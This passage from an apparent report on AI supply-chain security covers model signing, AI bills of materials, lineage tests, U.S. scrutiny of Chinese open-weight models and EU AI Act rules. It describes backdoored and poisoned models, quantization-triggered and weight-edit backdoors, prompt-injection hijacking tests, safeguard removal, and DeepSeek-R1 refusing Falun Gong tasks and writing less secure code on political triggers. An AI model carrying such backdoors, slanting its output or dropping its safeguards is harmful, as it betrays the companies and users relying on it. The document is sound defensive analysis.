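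Before loading the model, the publisher runs a tool that recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. The publisher should get Saffron's public key or account name from somewhere other than the download page. It must also specify which signer it expects, because a valid signature from a stranger proves very little. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) advises customers to decide whether they trust the signer before checking the signature. Checking for the expected signer would expose an attacker who had taken over a deleted account's name, provided that the signer's identity depends on more than that name.

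A signature alone would let an attacker swap the model for an older release that Saffron had also signed. The publisher can prevent this by recording the hash of the version it tested and accepting only that version. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes checking both the signature and the hash in KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of computers. Such systems often download a model again each time they start another copy of the service, so one manual check doesn't cover later downloads.

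The check adds little delay if the hashes are calculated during the download. Kliukovkin found that this added less than 0.1 per cent to delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 per cent. The main obstacle is that few systems run the check automatically. The KServe design was still a proposal in July 2026, and Maruseac described automatic checks in machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch as a hope for the future. Even an automatic check verifies the files only at the moment it runs, so another program with write access to the same storage could change them afterwards.

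### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Some of these models come from other developers. In the example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the customer checks a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 against NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published those files, but the customer still has to trust NVIDIA to have published a faithful version of Meta's model.

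IBM signs its Granite models, though IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* calls signing an experimental feature that may change in ways that break existing checks. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. A year later, Maruseac described this as something Kaggle does routinely. Uploaders don't have to do anything, but the signature ties the model to an account, and the customer still has to find out who is behind that account. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) also names Cohere, a developer of language models, as an adopter.

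Most of what companies download from open hubs is probably still unsigned. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21 per cent. That count is old and covers an earlier method, which signs individual changes to a repository, rather than OMS. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face did not publish the users' public keys needed to check those earlier signatures, so outsiders had to rely on the site's own "verified" label.

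Some publishers sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack through templates and other supporting files that the signature doesn't cover. Signing and checking the entire release stops the attack, but the study reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign everything because they expect users to edit those files. A company that edits a signed template should therefore sign its own version of the whole folder.

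### When the signed model is not the one that runs

A developer's signature covers only the original weights, so a company can't use it to check a quantized (compressed) copy made by a volunteer. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied how well outsiders could check such copies by repeating the compression and checking whether the files matched exactly.

Researchers took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and examined the 198 that contained model weights. None had published enough information for an outsider to fully reproduce the compression. For 148 of them, an outsider could get the original weights and any other data used in the compression, but none recorded the full software environment, including the compiler and its arithmetic settings, which affects how the numbers round. These results do not show how many of the repositories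 were signed.

Liu and Tsai then tried to repeat the compression for four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the 4-bit format they were testing. They then added two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, and reproduced seven of eight files on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. This suggests the problem is mostly poor record-keeping, which is fixable. One compiler setting gave identical files on every platform they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06 per cent.

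The volunteer's signature on the compressed file is weak evidence, because a dishonest volunteer can sign a backdoored copy. An exact match is much better evidence, because it shows that the file came from the original weights and that nobody altered it on the way. A near match is not enough. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights could pass for ordinary rounding differences, and that an edit aimed at particular weights could evade their statistical test altogether. A Lazarus edit changes a handful of neurons in one layer, which is well below 0.2 per cent of the weights.

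Even an exact match fails against the attack in which quantization is the trigger, because an honest compression activates the backdoor.

### What an AI bill of materials records

Software companies already use bills of materials to list the components of a program. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. It is most useful after a problem is discovered. If researchers find poisoned data in a public dataset, a company with good records can look up which of its models used that dataset without having to ask every supplier, some of whom may not answer.

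The two main formats for AI bills of materials are CycloneDX, which OWASP maintains with the standards body Ecma, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, reports that both can describe models, datasets, licences and lineage (the earlier models or datasets from which something was made). CycloneDX treats a model as a component and attaches a model card, a structured description of its training, performance and intended uses. SPDX has separate profiles for models and datasets and connects them through relationships such as "trained on". The format matters less to a buyer than whether the supplier fills in the fields.

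In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. Its roughly 50 elements, in seven groups, include a model's producer, hash, lineage and training methods, and the origin and processing of each dataset. The list is voluntary, and Friedman and Leiserson argue that it therefore can't serve as a minimum. They also object that entries such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They suggest starting with a shorter list of names, versions, hashes, licences and suppliers.

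Their shorter list is more realistic, but it leaves the information that matters most for poisoning until later. They consider the data's original source, and what anyone did to the data, among the hardest fields to standardise. Many large developers also treat their training data as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to mark such gaps as unknown, which at least lets a buyer compare suppliers by how much they leave out.

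The table shows an invented entry for Saffron's assistant and how much of it the cookery publisher could verify.

| Field | Saffron's entry | What the publisher can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Saffron Cook 1.2 | Nothing, since Saffron chooses the name |
| Producer | Saffron Software | Verifiable, if the signature matches a key known to be Saffron's |
| Model hash | A SHA-256 hash of each file | Verifiable by recalculating the hashes |
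| Base model | Barley-8B, with the hash of the official release | Partly, by comparing the two sets of weights |
| Fine-tuning data | 5,000 readers' letters, with a hash | Partly: if Saffron shares the letters, the hash identifies them, but Saffron's word is the only evidence that it trained on them and nothing else |
| Data processing | Removed duplicates and spam | Saffron's word |
| Base model's training data | Unknown | Nothing |
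| Security testing | No backdoor found | Saffron's word, unless the publisher repeats the tests |

Even if every entry were true, the assistant could still recommend the custard powder. The dataset that Saffron honestly lists would include a few hundred poisoned letters about rhubarb, and the hash would cover their text too.

Signing the bill of materials shows who made these statements but does not make them more accurate. OpenSSF plans for the next major version of OMS to hold several signed statements about a model in one file, for example that it is a quantized copy of another model or got a certain score in a test. Maruseac notes that one proposed format does not yet prevent somebody from deleting a line. A deletion could keep a customer from seeing an unfavourable statement.

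The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group best known for its standard for signed records of how a photograph or video was made and edited, has extended that standard to models and datasets. A C2PA record can list the datasets and earlier models used to make a model as its "ingredients". This suits a company that already uses C2PA for its media and wants to trace a picture back to the model that generated it. But NVIDIA, IBM and Kaggle sign models with OMS, so a company that only wants to vet language models will probably find OMS more useful. Like other signed statements, a C2PA record can be inaccurate, because the signer supplies the list of ingredients.

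### Hardware attestation

A customer that uses a model through a vendor's interface has no files to hash. Hardware attestation could give that customer some evidence about which model is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The processor calculates hashes of the program and model loaded there and signs them with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the version it tested. The hashes won't match if the vendor has replaced the model.

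The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and to know that the attested program uses the attested model for its answers. The hardware would also attest a poisoned model. Attestation is therefore most useful to a company that has already vetted a particular version and wants to be sure it is getting that version.

Parts of this technology are in use. KServe can decrypt a model inside a trusted execution environment, which keeps the weights secret, but Kliukovkin points out that secrecy doesn't show whether the model is the right one. OpenSSF's working group on checking model integrity with graphics processors, a collaboration between Intel and Purdue University, only started around the beginning of 2026. The customer needs a vendor that has suitable processors and is willing to publish hashes. So for now, a large customer could ask for attestation in a contract, but a small one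 will usually have to accept what the vendor offers.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

If a supplier names the wrong base model, a statistical test can help expose the mistake or lie. It estimates how likely the similarity between two models would be if their developers had trained them separately.

One such test uses the order of the neurons. When developers train two models from different random starting points, the fiftieth neuron in a layer of one has no special connection to the fiftieth neuron in the other. A fine-tuned copy, however, mostly keeps its base model's neurons in their places. The tester measures how similar the neurons in matching positions are, then shuffles one model's neurons many times and measures again. The result is

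*p* = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar as the original order) / (1 + total number of shuffles)

If the models are unrelated, the original order should do no better than a random one. If it beats 999 random shuffles, *p* is 0.001, which is strong evidence of a shared origin. The test needs both sets of weights but takes little compute because it requires no training. A tester who has only a vendor's interface can check whether two models' answers agree more often than those of unrelated models, though models trained on similar data may agree even without a shared origin.

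These tests are still mainly research methods. A supplier that wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange the neurons, which defeats the simple version above. A low *p* also doesn't show which model came first, since either could be the parent or both could come from a third. Most importantly, a poisoned fine-tune of Barley-8B would pass, because it does descend from Barley-8B. The test can expose a false entry in a bill of materials, but a company still has to examine what changed between the two models to look for tampering.

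### Proving what a model was trained on

Stronger evidence about training data would help with the fields in an AI bill of materials that buyers currently have to trust the supplier to fill in correctly. One way to provide it is for the developer to save checkpoints throughout training and publish hashes of the checkpoints and of the data used between them, in order. An auditor later repeats the training between some randomly chosen pairs of consecutive checkpoints and checks that the results match. The developer can't change the records afterwards without changing the hashes.

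Repeating 1 per cent of the segments takes about 1 per cent of the original computing power, which is a small amount for a small fine-tune but a large amount for a large pretrained model. It also catches only widespread cheating. If the developer falsified *m* of *N* segments and the auditor checks *k* of them, the chance that the auditor misses all the false ones is roughly (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*. With one false segment in 1,000 and ten checks, the auditor would miss it 99 per cent of the time.

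Rounding is a problem here too, because training on different hardware gives slightly different weights. The auditor therefore has to accept near matches and could miss a small amount of tampering. Liu and Tsai encountered this problem in quantization, a far simpler calculation than training. The auditor also needs to see the data, which most developers would refuse to show a customer but might show an independent auditor.

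A developer can also train a model inside trusted hardware that signs a record of what went in. Kliukovkin describes a research system called Atlas that uses trusted hardware and public logs to document a model's full life cycle, and a second new OpenSSF group plans to build on it. Suppliers of large models are unlikely to offer this kind of proof soon. A firm like Saffron, with 5,000 letters and a short training run, could more easily let a customer repeat the whole process.

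Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer used the listed data. If the list included 250 poisoned web pages, the proof would be valid even though the model would have a backdoor.

### Which attacks a signature would stop

The attacks described so far show the limits of signing most clearly. The table assumes that the customer checks the publisher's signature correctly before loading the model.

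| Attack | Would the check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the weights on a hub | Yes |
| A stranger takes over a deleted account's name | Yes, if the customer expects the original signer |
| Somebody adds a backdoor to the chat template | Yes, if the signature covers the template |
| A volunteer publishes a backdoored quantized copy | No, the developer's signature doesn't cover it |
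| An employee edits the weights before the company signs them | No |
| An outsider poisons web pages that the developer collects | No |
| A developer releases a base model built to leak data | No, the developer signs it like any other release |

Signing takes little effort and is nearly certain to stop attackers who come between the publisher and the customer. No scanner can match that, but signing does nothing about poison that was already in the model when the publisher signed it. Maruseac mentions cases in which interns sabotaged each other's training by altering a checkpoint from which training later resumed. If the company had signed only the finished model, the signature would still have been valid. Signing every checkpoint as soon as the software saved it would have exposed the change, provided that the interns couldn't use the signing key.

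A signature from a dishonest publisher is still somewhat useful, because the publisher can't easily deny having released the file. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that customers who discover a false claim can stop trusting whoever signed it. By then, a chip designer may already have lost its layouts. The risk of exposure deters suppliers with a reputation to protect, but it does much less to deter an anonymous uploader who can open another account.

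## Chinese open-weight models in American companies

A signature can show that a file came from Alibaba or DeepSeek, but a company still has to decide whether it trusts those developers. That decision has become politically contentious in the United States because many of the best open-weight models come from China. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two committees of the House of Representatives published a report warning American companies against such models. Hidden behaviour is only one of the concerns they raise, and the evidence for most of the others is stronger.

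### The House report

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) used three companies as case studies. In April they first wrote to Airbnb, the short-term rental platform, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They added the food delivery company DoorDash in July, according to the news agency story *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026). All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff.

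| Company | Chinese models it uses | What the committees learned |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, on servers in the United States | One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models | Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in Cursor, on it, which became public only when an independent developer recognised the base |
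| DoorDash | 25 model families that each cost at least 5,000 dollars to run | Replacing one model could take up to six months, but DoorDash could switch away from most of the others almost immediately |

The companies chose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems. The best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Bot Mutiny's news article on the report. A company that wants to keep its data in-house and avoid Chinese models may therefore have to accept a weaker model.

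Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Anyone can download open weights for free, so it is hard to tell from a company's accounts which models it uses. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading model hub, though people may download a model without using it. American companies are free to use Chinese models, as CNBC noted in a story relayed by Slashdot, although some government departments have banned them.

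The chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Chinese network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They argue that models are harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can download, adapt and rename one. Anysphere's case supports this argument, since Cursor's users had no easy way to learn what Composer 2 was built on. DoorDash's answers suggest that removing a model would often be much easier than removing Huawei's equipment was. But if researchers found a backdoor in the one model that takes six months to replace, DoorDash would have to switch off part of its service or keep running a model it knew was poisoned.

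*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

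Mark Montgomery, of the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will always put lower costs ahead of security. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies. Both sources have an obvious position to defend, and neither offers evidence about what is in the models.

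### No public evidence of a planted backdoor

Nobody has publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to an August 2026 Rest of World article by Viola Zhou, summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that there has never been solid evidence to support officials' fear of backdoors. The House report has a classified annex, so the government may know more than it has published, but companies can't base their decisions on evidence they haven't seen.

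The committees' fifth finding is that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is true of any model. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees support the finding with research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, and with the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Removing most of GLM-5.3's safeguards cost an estimated 4,400 dollars and cut its refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. This makes the model useful to criminals but does not cause a company's own copy to work against the company.

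The committees also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that six developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, collected billions of tokens of output from American models to train their own. The agencies say the developers broke the American companies' terms of use and hid where the requests came from. A company may reasonably trust a developer less for this, but copying a model's abilities is different from planting a backdoor.

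CNAS (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that wide adoption of these models gives the Chinese government leverage and spreads security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". For a drug maker, an accidental weakness in a model can do as much harm as a planted one. Ordinary test questions can reveal many accidental weaknesses, but they seldom reveal a backdoor.

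### What the government's evaluations measured

The most systematic public tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. (The newest entries in NIST's list of publications call it CAISSI.) The table includes its latest evaluations of the two best-known families, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. It also includes earlier evaluations and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which describes the security tests in most detail. The 2025 DeepSeek figures come from Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) and CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

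| Model | Date | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | September 2025 | The most secure one was 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions; the models complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests that used a jailbreak, against 8 per cent for American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | It agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, and 7 per cent in English |
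| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Its overall ability was about eight months behind the leading American models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No publicly known attack hijacked it as an agent, but it helped with every hacking task in one set of ten |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | It completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

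None of these evaluations searched for backdoors. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the UK AI Security Institute, covered only the model's hacking ability and whether its safeguards prevented hacking. The institutes first published it on 23 July, before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so outsiders could not yet inspect them. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking cover ability and censorship, and its GLM-5.2 assessment covers ability, hijacking and safeguards. None of the three mentions a test for planted triggers. CAISI estimated how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the US frontier from tests of ability, such as software and science problems, which a well-made backdoor would not affect. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 Pro was the most capable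 Chinese model CAISI had assessed at the time.

CAISI's hijacking tests are the most relevant to a company with secrets. CAISI hides instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents that an agent reads, then checks whether the agent carries them out. This is prompt injection, so the test measures how easily an outsider can take control of an unpoisoned model. A poisoned model could resist every such attack and still respond to its trigger. The test matters anyway, because an attacker who can easily hijack an agent has little need for a backdoor.

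Chinese models differ widely in how well they resist hijacking on this test. DeepSeek's models did badly in 2025, but in 2026 GLM-5.2 withstood the best of 31 public attacks in every scenario. When CAISI then used software that keeps inventing and improving attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. A company that rejected every Chinese model because of DeepSeek's score would also exclude GLM-5.2, despite its better results.

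Part of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models also comes from how their developers release them. CAISI tested the closed American models with their vendors' filters switched on, as ordinary customers get them. It downloaded the Chinese weights and ran them on its own servers without such filters. This is a fair comparison of what a customer would get, but an American open-weight model would also come without a vendor's filters, so a company would have to add its own to an open-weight model from either country.

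CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which has an interest in the outcome. When NIST released the first DeepSeek evaluation, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's measurements look more even-handed than his statement. For example, CAISI described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and its security results as mixed.

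### The CrowdStrike experiment

The closest thing to public evidence of a backdoor comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, which sells security software, tested whether irrelevant political details in a prompt affected the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote. It ran a downloaded copy of the 671-billion-parameter model, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not influence the results.

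The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for. A description might name a kind of organisation, a place or group, both or neither. They sent each of the 6,050 prompts five times, producing 30,250 answers, and had another AI model score the security of each answer. To check that model, a person independently scored 85 of the answers, and the model was 91 per cent accurate at judging whether code was vulnerable.

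DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 per cent of its answers when the prompt had no added description, and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

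The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description had 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each), so the gap is between about 48 vulnerable answers and 68. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 per cent of the time. With 120 descriptions compared against the baseline, a few such gaps would be expected even if political words had no effect. The overall pattern is more convincing because each place or group appeared in at least a dozen descriptions on average. Random scoring mistakes would also tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, unless the scoring model was more likely to mark code as vulnerable when it mentioned a sensitive group.

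DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, the model's reasoning contained a full plan for the task, but its final answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" and concludes that it must be in the weights, since nothing else could have blocked the answer.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that, as a side effect of training to satisfy Chinese rules on political content, the model may have learned to associate certain names with something bad and then behaved badly in general when they appeared. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

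FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the think tank where Montgomery works, raises the possibility that the effect is intentional. Its size makes this less likely. In the experiments described earlier, deliberately planted backdoors often worked on more than 90 per cent of triggered inputs, while the Tibet reference spoiled about 8 extra answers in 100. A saboteur might prefer a small effect that looks accidental, so the numbers do not rule out intent. But an accident explains them at least as well, and nobody has produced evidence that the effect was planned.

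For a company, the cause matters less than the consequences. In 1,000 pieces of code written for the Tibetan control system, it could expect about 270 vulnerable ones instead of 190. A review that catches the usual 190 should also catch most of the other 80 or so. The experiment is still relevant to chip designers, because Taiwan was among the places tested and its name is likely to appear in the paperwork of any company whose chips are made there. CrowdStrike does not list Taiwan among the words with the clearest effect, but a chip designer could easily test it on its own tasks.

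### What isolation and inspection achieve

The best argument for downloaded Chinese models is that a company can control where they run. IANS reports that even the committees accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. When a company uses a Chinese developer's own service, every question goes to the developer. The inquiry covered both uses, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), so its warnings do not all apply equally to a company that runs the weights itself.

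Isolation only stops payloads that need a connection, so it does not prevent sabotage or biased advice. It also does not prevent every leak. Airbnb's assistant answers guests and hosts, so if its base model had been built to leak fine-tuning data, the model's provider could extract that data by asking the assistant questions. No evidence suggests that Qwen was built this way, but a company in Airbnb's position should still know whether its fine-tuning data contained anything it would not show a customer.

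Open weights also let a company search the model for backdoors, though no search can prove that it has none. If the company suspects the developer itself, it has no trusted original to compare the model with. A closed American vendor rarely allows such a search, but its customers have a contract with it and can sue it more easily than a Chinese developer. A company that picks the American vendor is relying on a legal relationship instead of its own tests, which is reasonable as long as it knows this.

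Some experts oppose bans because owners can retrain a model to remove its censorship. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told Semafor that research on such retraining calls into question whether bans make sense, since the models are "raw materials". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Rest of World that developers can train out the censorship and label products built on Chinese models. Retraining is a good answer to censorship, because anyone can check the result by asking the model about Tiananmen Square, but it is a much weaker answer to a backdoor, because nobody can check whether the backdoor is gone without knowing its trigger.

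### Whether American and European models are safer

An outsider who poisons web pages can affect a developer in any country, because developers in California, Paris and Beijing all collect text from the same public web. The 250-document experiment did not depend on who trained the model. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, similarly argues that the difficulty of auditing AI supply chains is "not about China, but about AI as a technology".

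Governments already influence American models through their training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies showing that government control of the media affects what language models write, because state-controlled text gets into the data. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese state media influences answers about China in this way. It also describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board of models from four American developers, including Meta. The models refused requests to criticise a government more than twice as often when its country restricted political speech. These findings show that a government can shape a foreign model without access to its developer. They don't show that anyone planted a backdoor, and much state propaganda was written for human readers.

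Deference to power is not limited to Chinese models. Uren (2025) discusses the CrowdStrike result alongside Grok, Elon Musk's American model, under the headline that both "toe the party line". The comparison concerns bias, which users can observe, and a buyer can learn little from it about hidden triggers in either model.

A model's country of origin matters mainly because the developer itself could poison the model. A dishonest developer can do this far more thoroughly than a stranger who posts web pages, and a government that controls the developer could order it to do so. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law already requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so the state has real power over what models write. An American chip designer's layouts would also be valuable to Chinese industry. A European company might ask similar questions about American developers, although the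 American and Chinese governments have different legal powers and different reasons to use them. A model's origin therefore helps identify who might have a motive to poison it, but it is not evidence that they did.

A model's origin is also hard to establish. One of the smaller models in CrowdStrike's tests was a version of Meta's Llama, an American model, that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. It often showed the political effect more strongly than R1. Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese model. A purchasing rule based only on the seller's location would allow both kinds of model if an American company sold them. A rule covering every model built on or trained on the output of a Chinese model would require records that many sellers don't publish.

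### How companies vet the models they use

People who secure AI systems worry about poisoning, but not above all else, judging by the votes that put it fifth in OWASP's ranking. The three companies in the House report show in more detail what happens when a business adopts a model.

DoorDash had authorised all 25 model families it reported in its answer, but it counted only those with at least 5,000 dollars in computing and operating costs. That threshold measures how much a model is used rather than how dangerous it is. An agent that runs once a month could cost a few dollars and still have access to a company's most valuable file. A chip designer would do better to list its models by what they can read and do, and to include the experiments that engineers run on their own machines.

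Anysphere's customers could not vet the base model because they did not know its name. A buyer can ask for a contract that names the base model and requires notice of any change. If the seller refuses, the buyer should assume that the base could be any popular open-weight model and set the product's permissions accordingly.

CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough. A company can do this by running the same tasks with and without the names of its own projects, customers and locations. It would need about 410 answers with the names and 410 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the share of vulnerable code from 19 to 27 per cent. Automatic scoring makes a test of this size inexpensive, and the method works equally well on a Chinese model, an American one or a product whose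 base model is undisclosed. However, it tests only the words the company thinks to include, and comparing rates of vulnerable code would not reveal a payload that steals data.

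## Laws and public standards that address poisoning

The House chairmen have only made recommendations, but some public rules on poisoning already exist. The European Union's AI Act requires certain products to resist attacks including data poisoning and model poisoning. A European standard sets out what developers and their customers should do about these attacks, and the US defence law for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI contractors. These rules apply to different companies from different dates, and none of them requires a supplier to show that its model has no backdoor.

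### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on "pre-trained components used in training". The Act calls the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning.

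"Model poisoning" in the Act therefore means something like a tampered base model. A Lazarus edit to a finished model doesn't fit the definition if nobody trains the model afterwards. Such an edit should still fall under the article's general duty to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how a system behaves. But a provider that poisons its own product is not a third party, and it's debatable whether an employee with permission to edit the weights is an unauthorised third party.

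The words "where appropriate" let the provider decide which measures its risks justify. Article 15 also sets no metric for resistance to poisoning. Providers must state their system's accuracy, with the relevant metrics, in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's page *Article 15*. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover cybersecurity too, but a provider could meet that requirement with a written description, without giving a detection rate. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, but the provision on benchmarks does not mention cybersecurity.

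Providers do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices.

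Many systems will be exempt from Article 15 for longer. If a provider sells the first unit of a system before the start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing the AI model inside such a tool might count as a significant change. If so, a provider that replaced a suspect model would take on the full set of duties, which it could avoid by leaving the model in place.

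### How a provider shows that it complies

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this itself. According to the July amendment, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems under Annex III, such as those that identify people by their faces. For regulated products, the assessment follows the product's own safety law, which may involve an outside body.

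If a provider follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal for this purpose. The amendment gives delays in the standards as one of the main reasons for the postponement. It asks the Commission to have them ready in time but sets no date for one on cybersecurity. A provider preparing now should check the Official Journal before assuming that a particular security standard carries this presumption.

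The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, offers another way to comply. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but only as far as its declaration of conformity covers that part. A declaration that covers only passwords, updates and ordinary software flaws should therefore not be enough for poisoning, though in practice that will depend on how closely regulators read the declarations.

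### Business uses outside Article 15

Most AI uses at a chip designer or drug maker are probably not high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of Annex III uses. An assistant that reads circuit layouts or ranks compounds for a research team doesn't resemble any of these.

Such an assistant is also unlikely to count as a safety component of a regulated product. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one meant to reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. According to the amendment's preamble, systems meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience have no safety function.

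A drug maker could therefore be legally required to guard against poisoning in the model that sorts its job applications but not in the model that contains information about its unpatented compounds. That is reasonable for a law meant to protect the public, but a company can't use the Act's risk categories to decide which of its models need the most care.

Publishing a model's weights does not by itself create duties under Article 15 either. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the original proposal for the law, explains that the cybersecurity requirement applies to a whole AI system and that a model alone is not a system. The duty falls on the company that builds a high-risk product from the weights, and that company may know very little about how the developer trained them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence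 Act* (2025) analyses the separate requirements in Article 55 for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Those requirements apply to the developers of the most capable models, so they would rarely cover a stranger's fine-tuned copy on a public hub.

### ETSI EN 304 223, the European baseline

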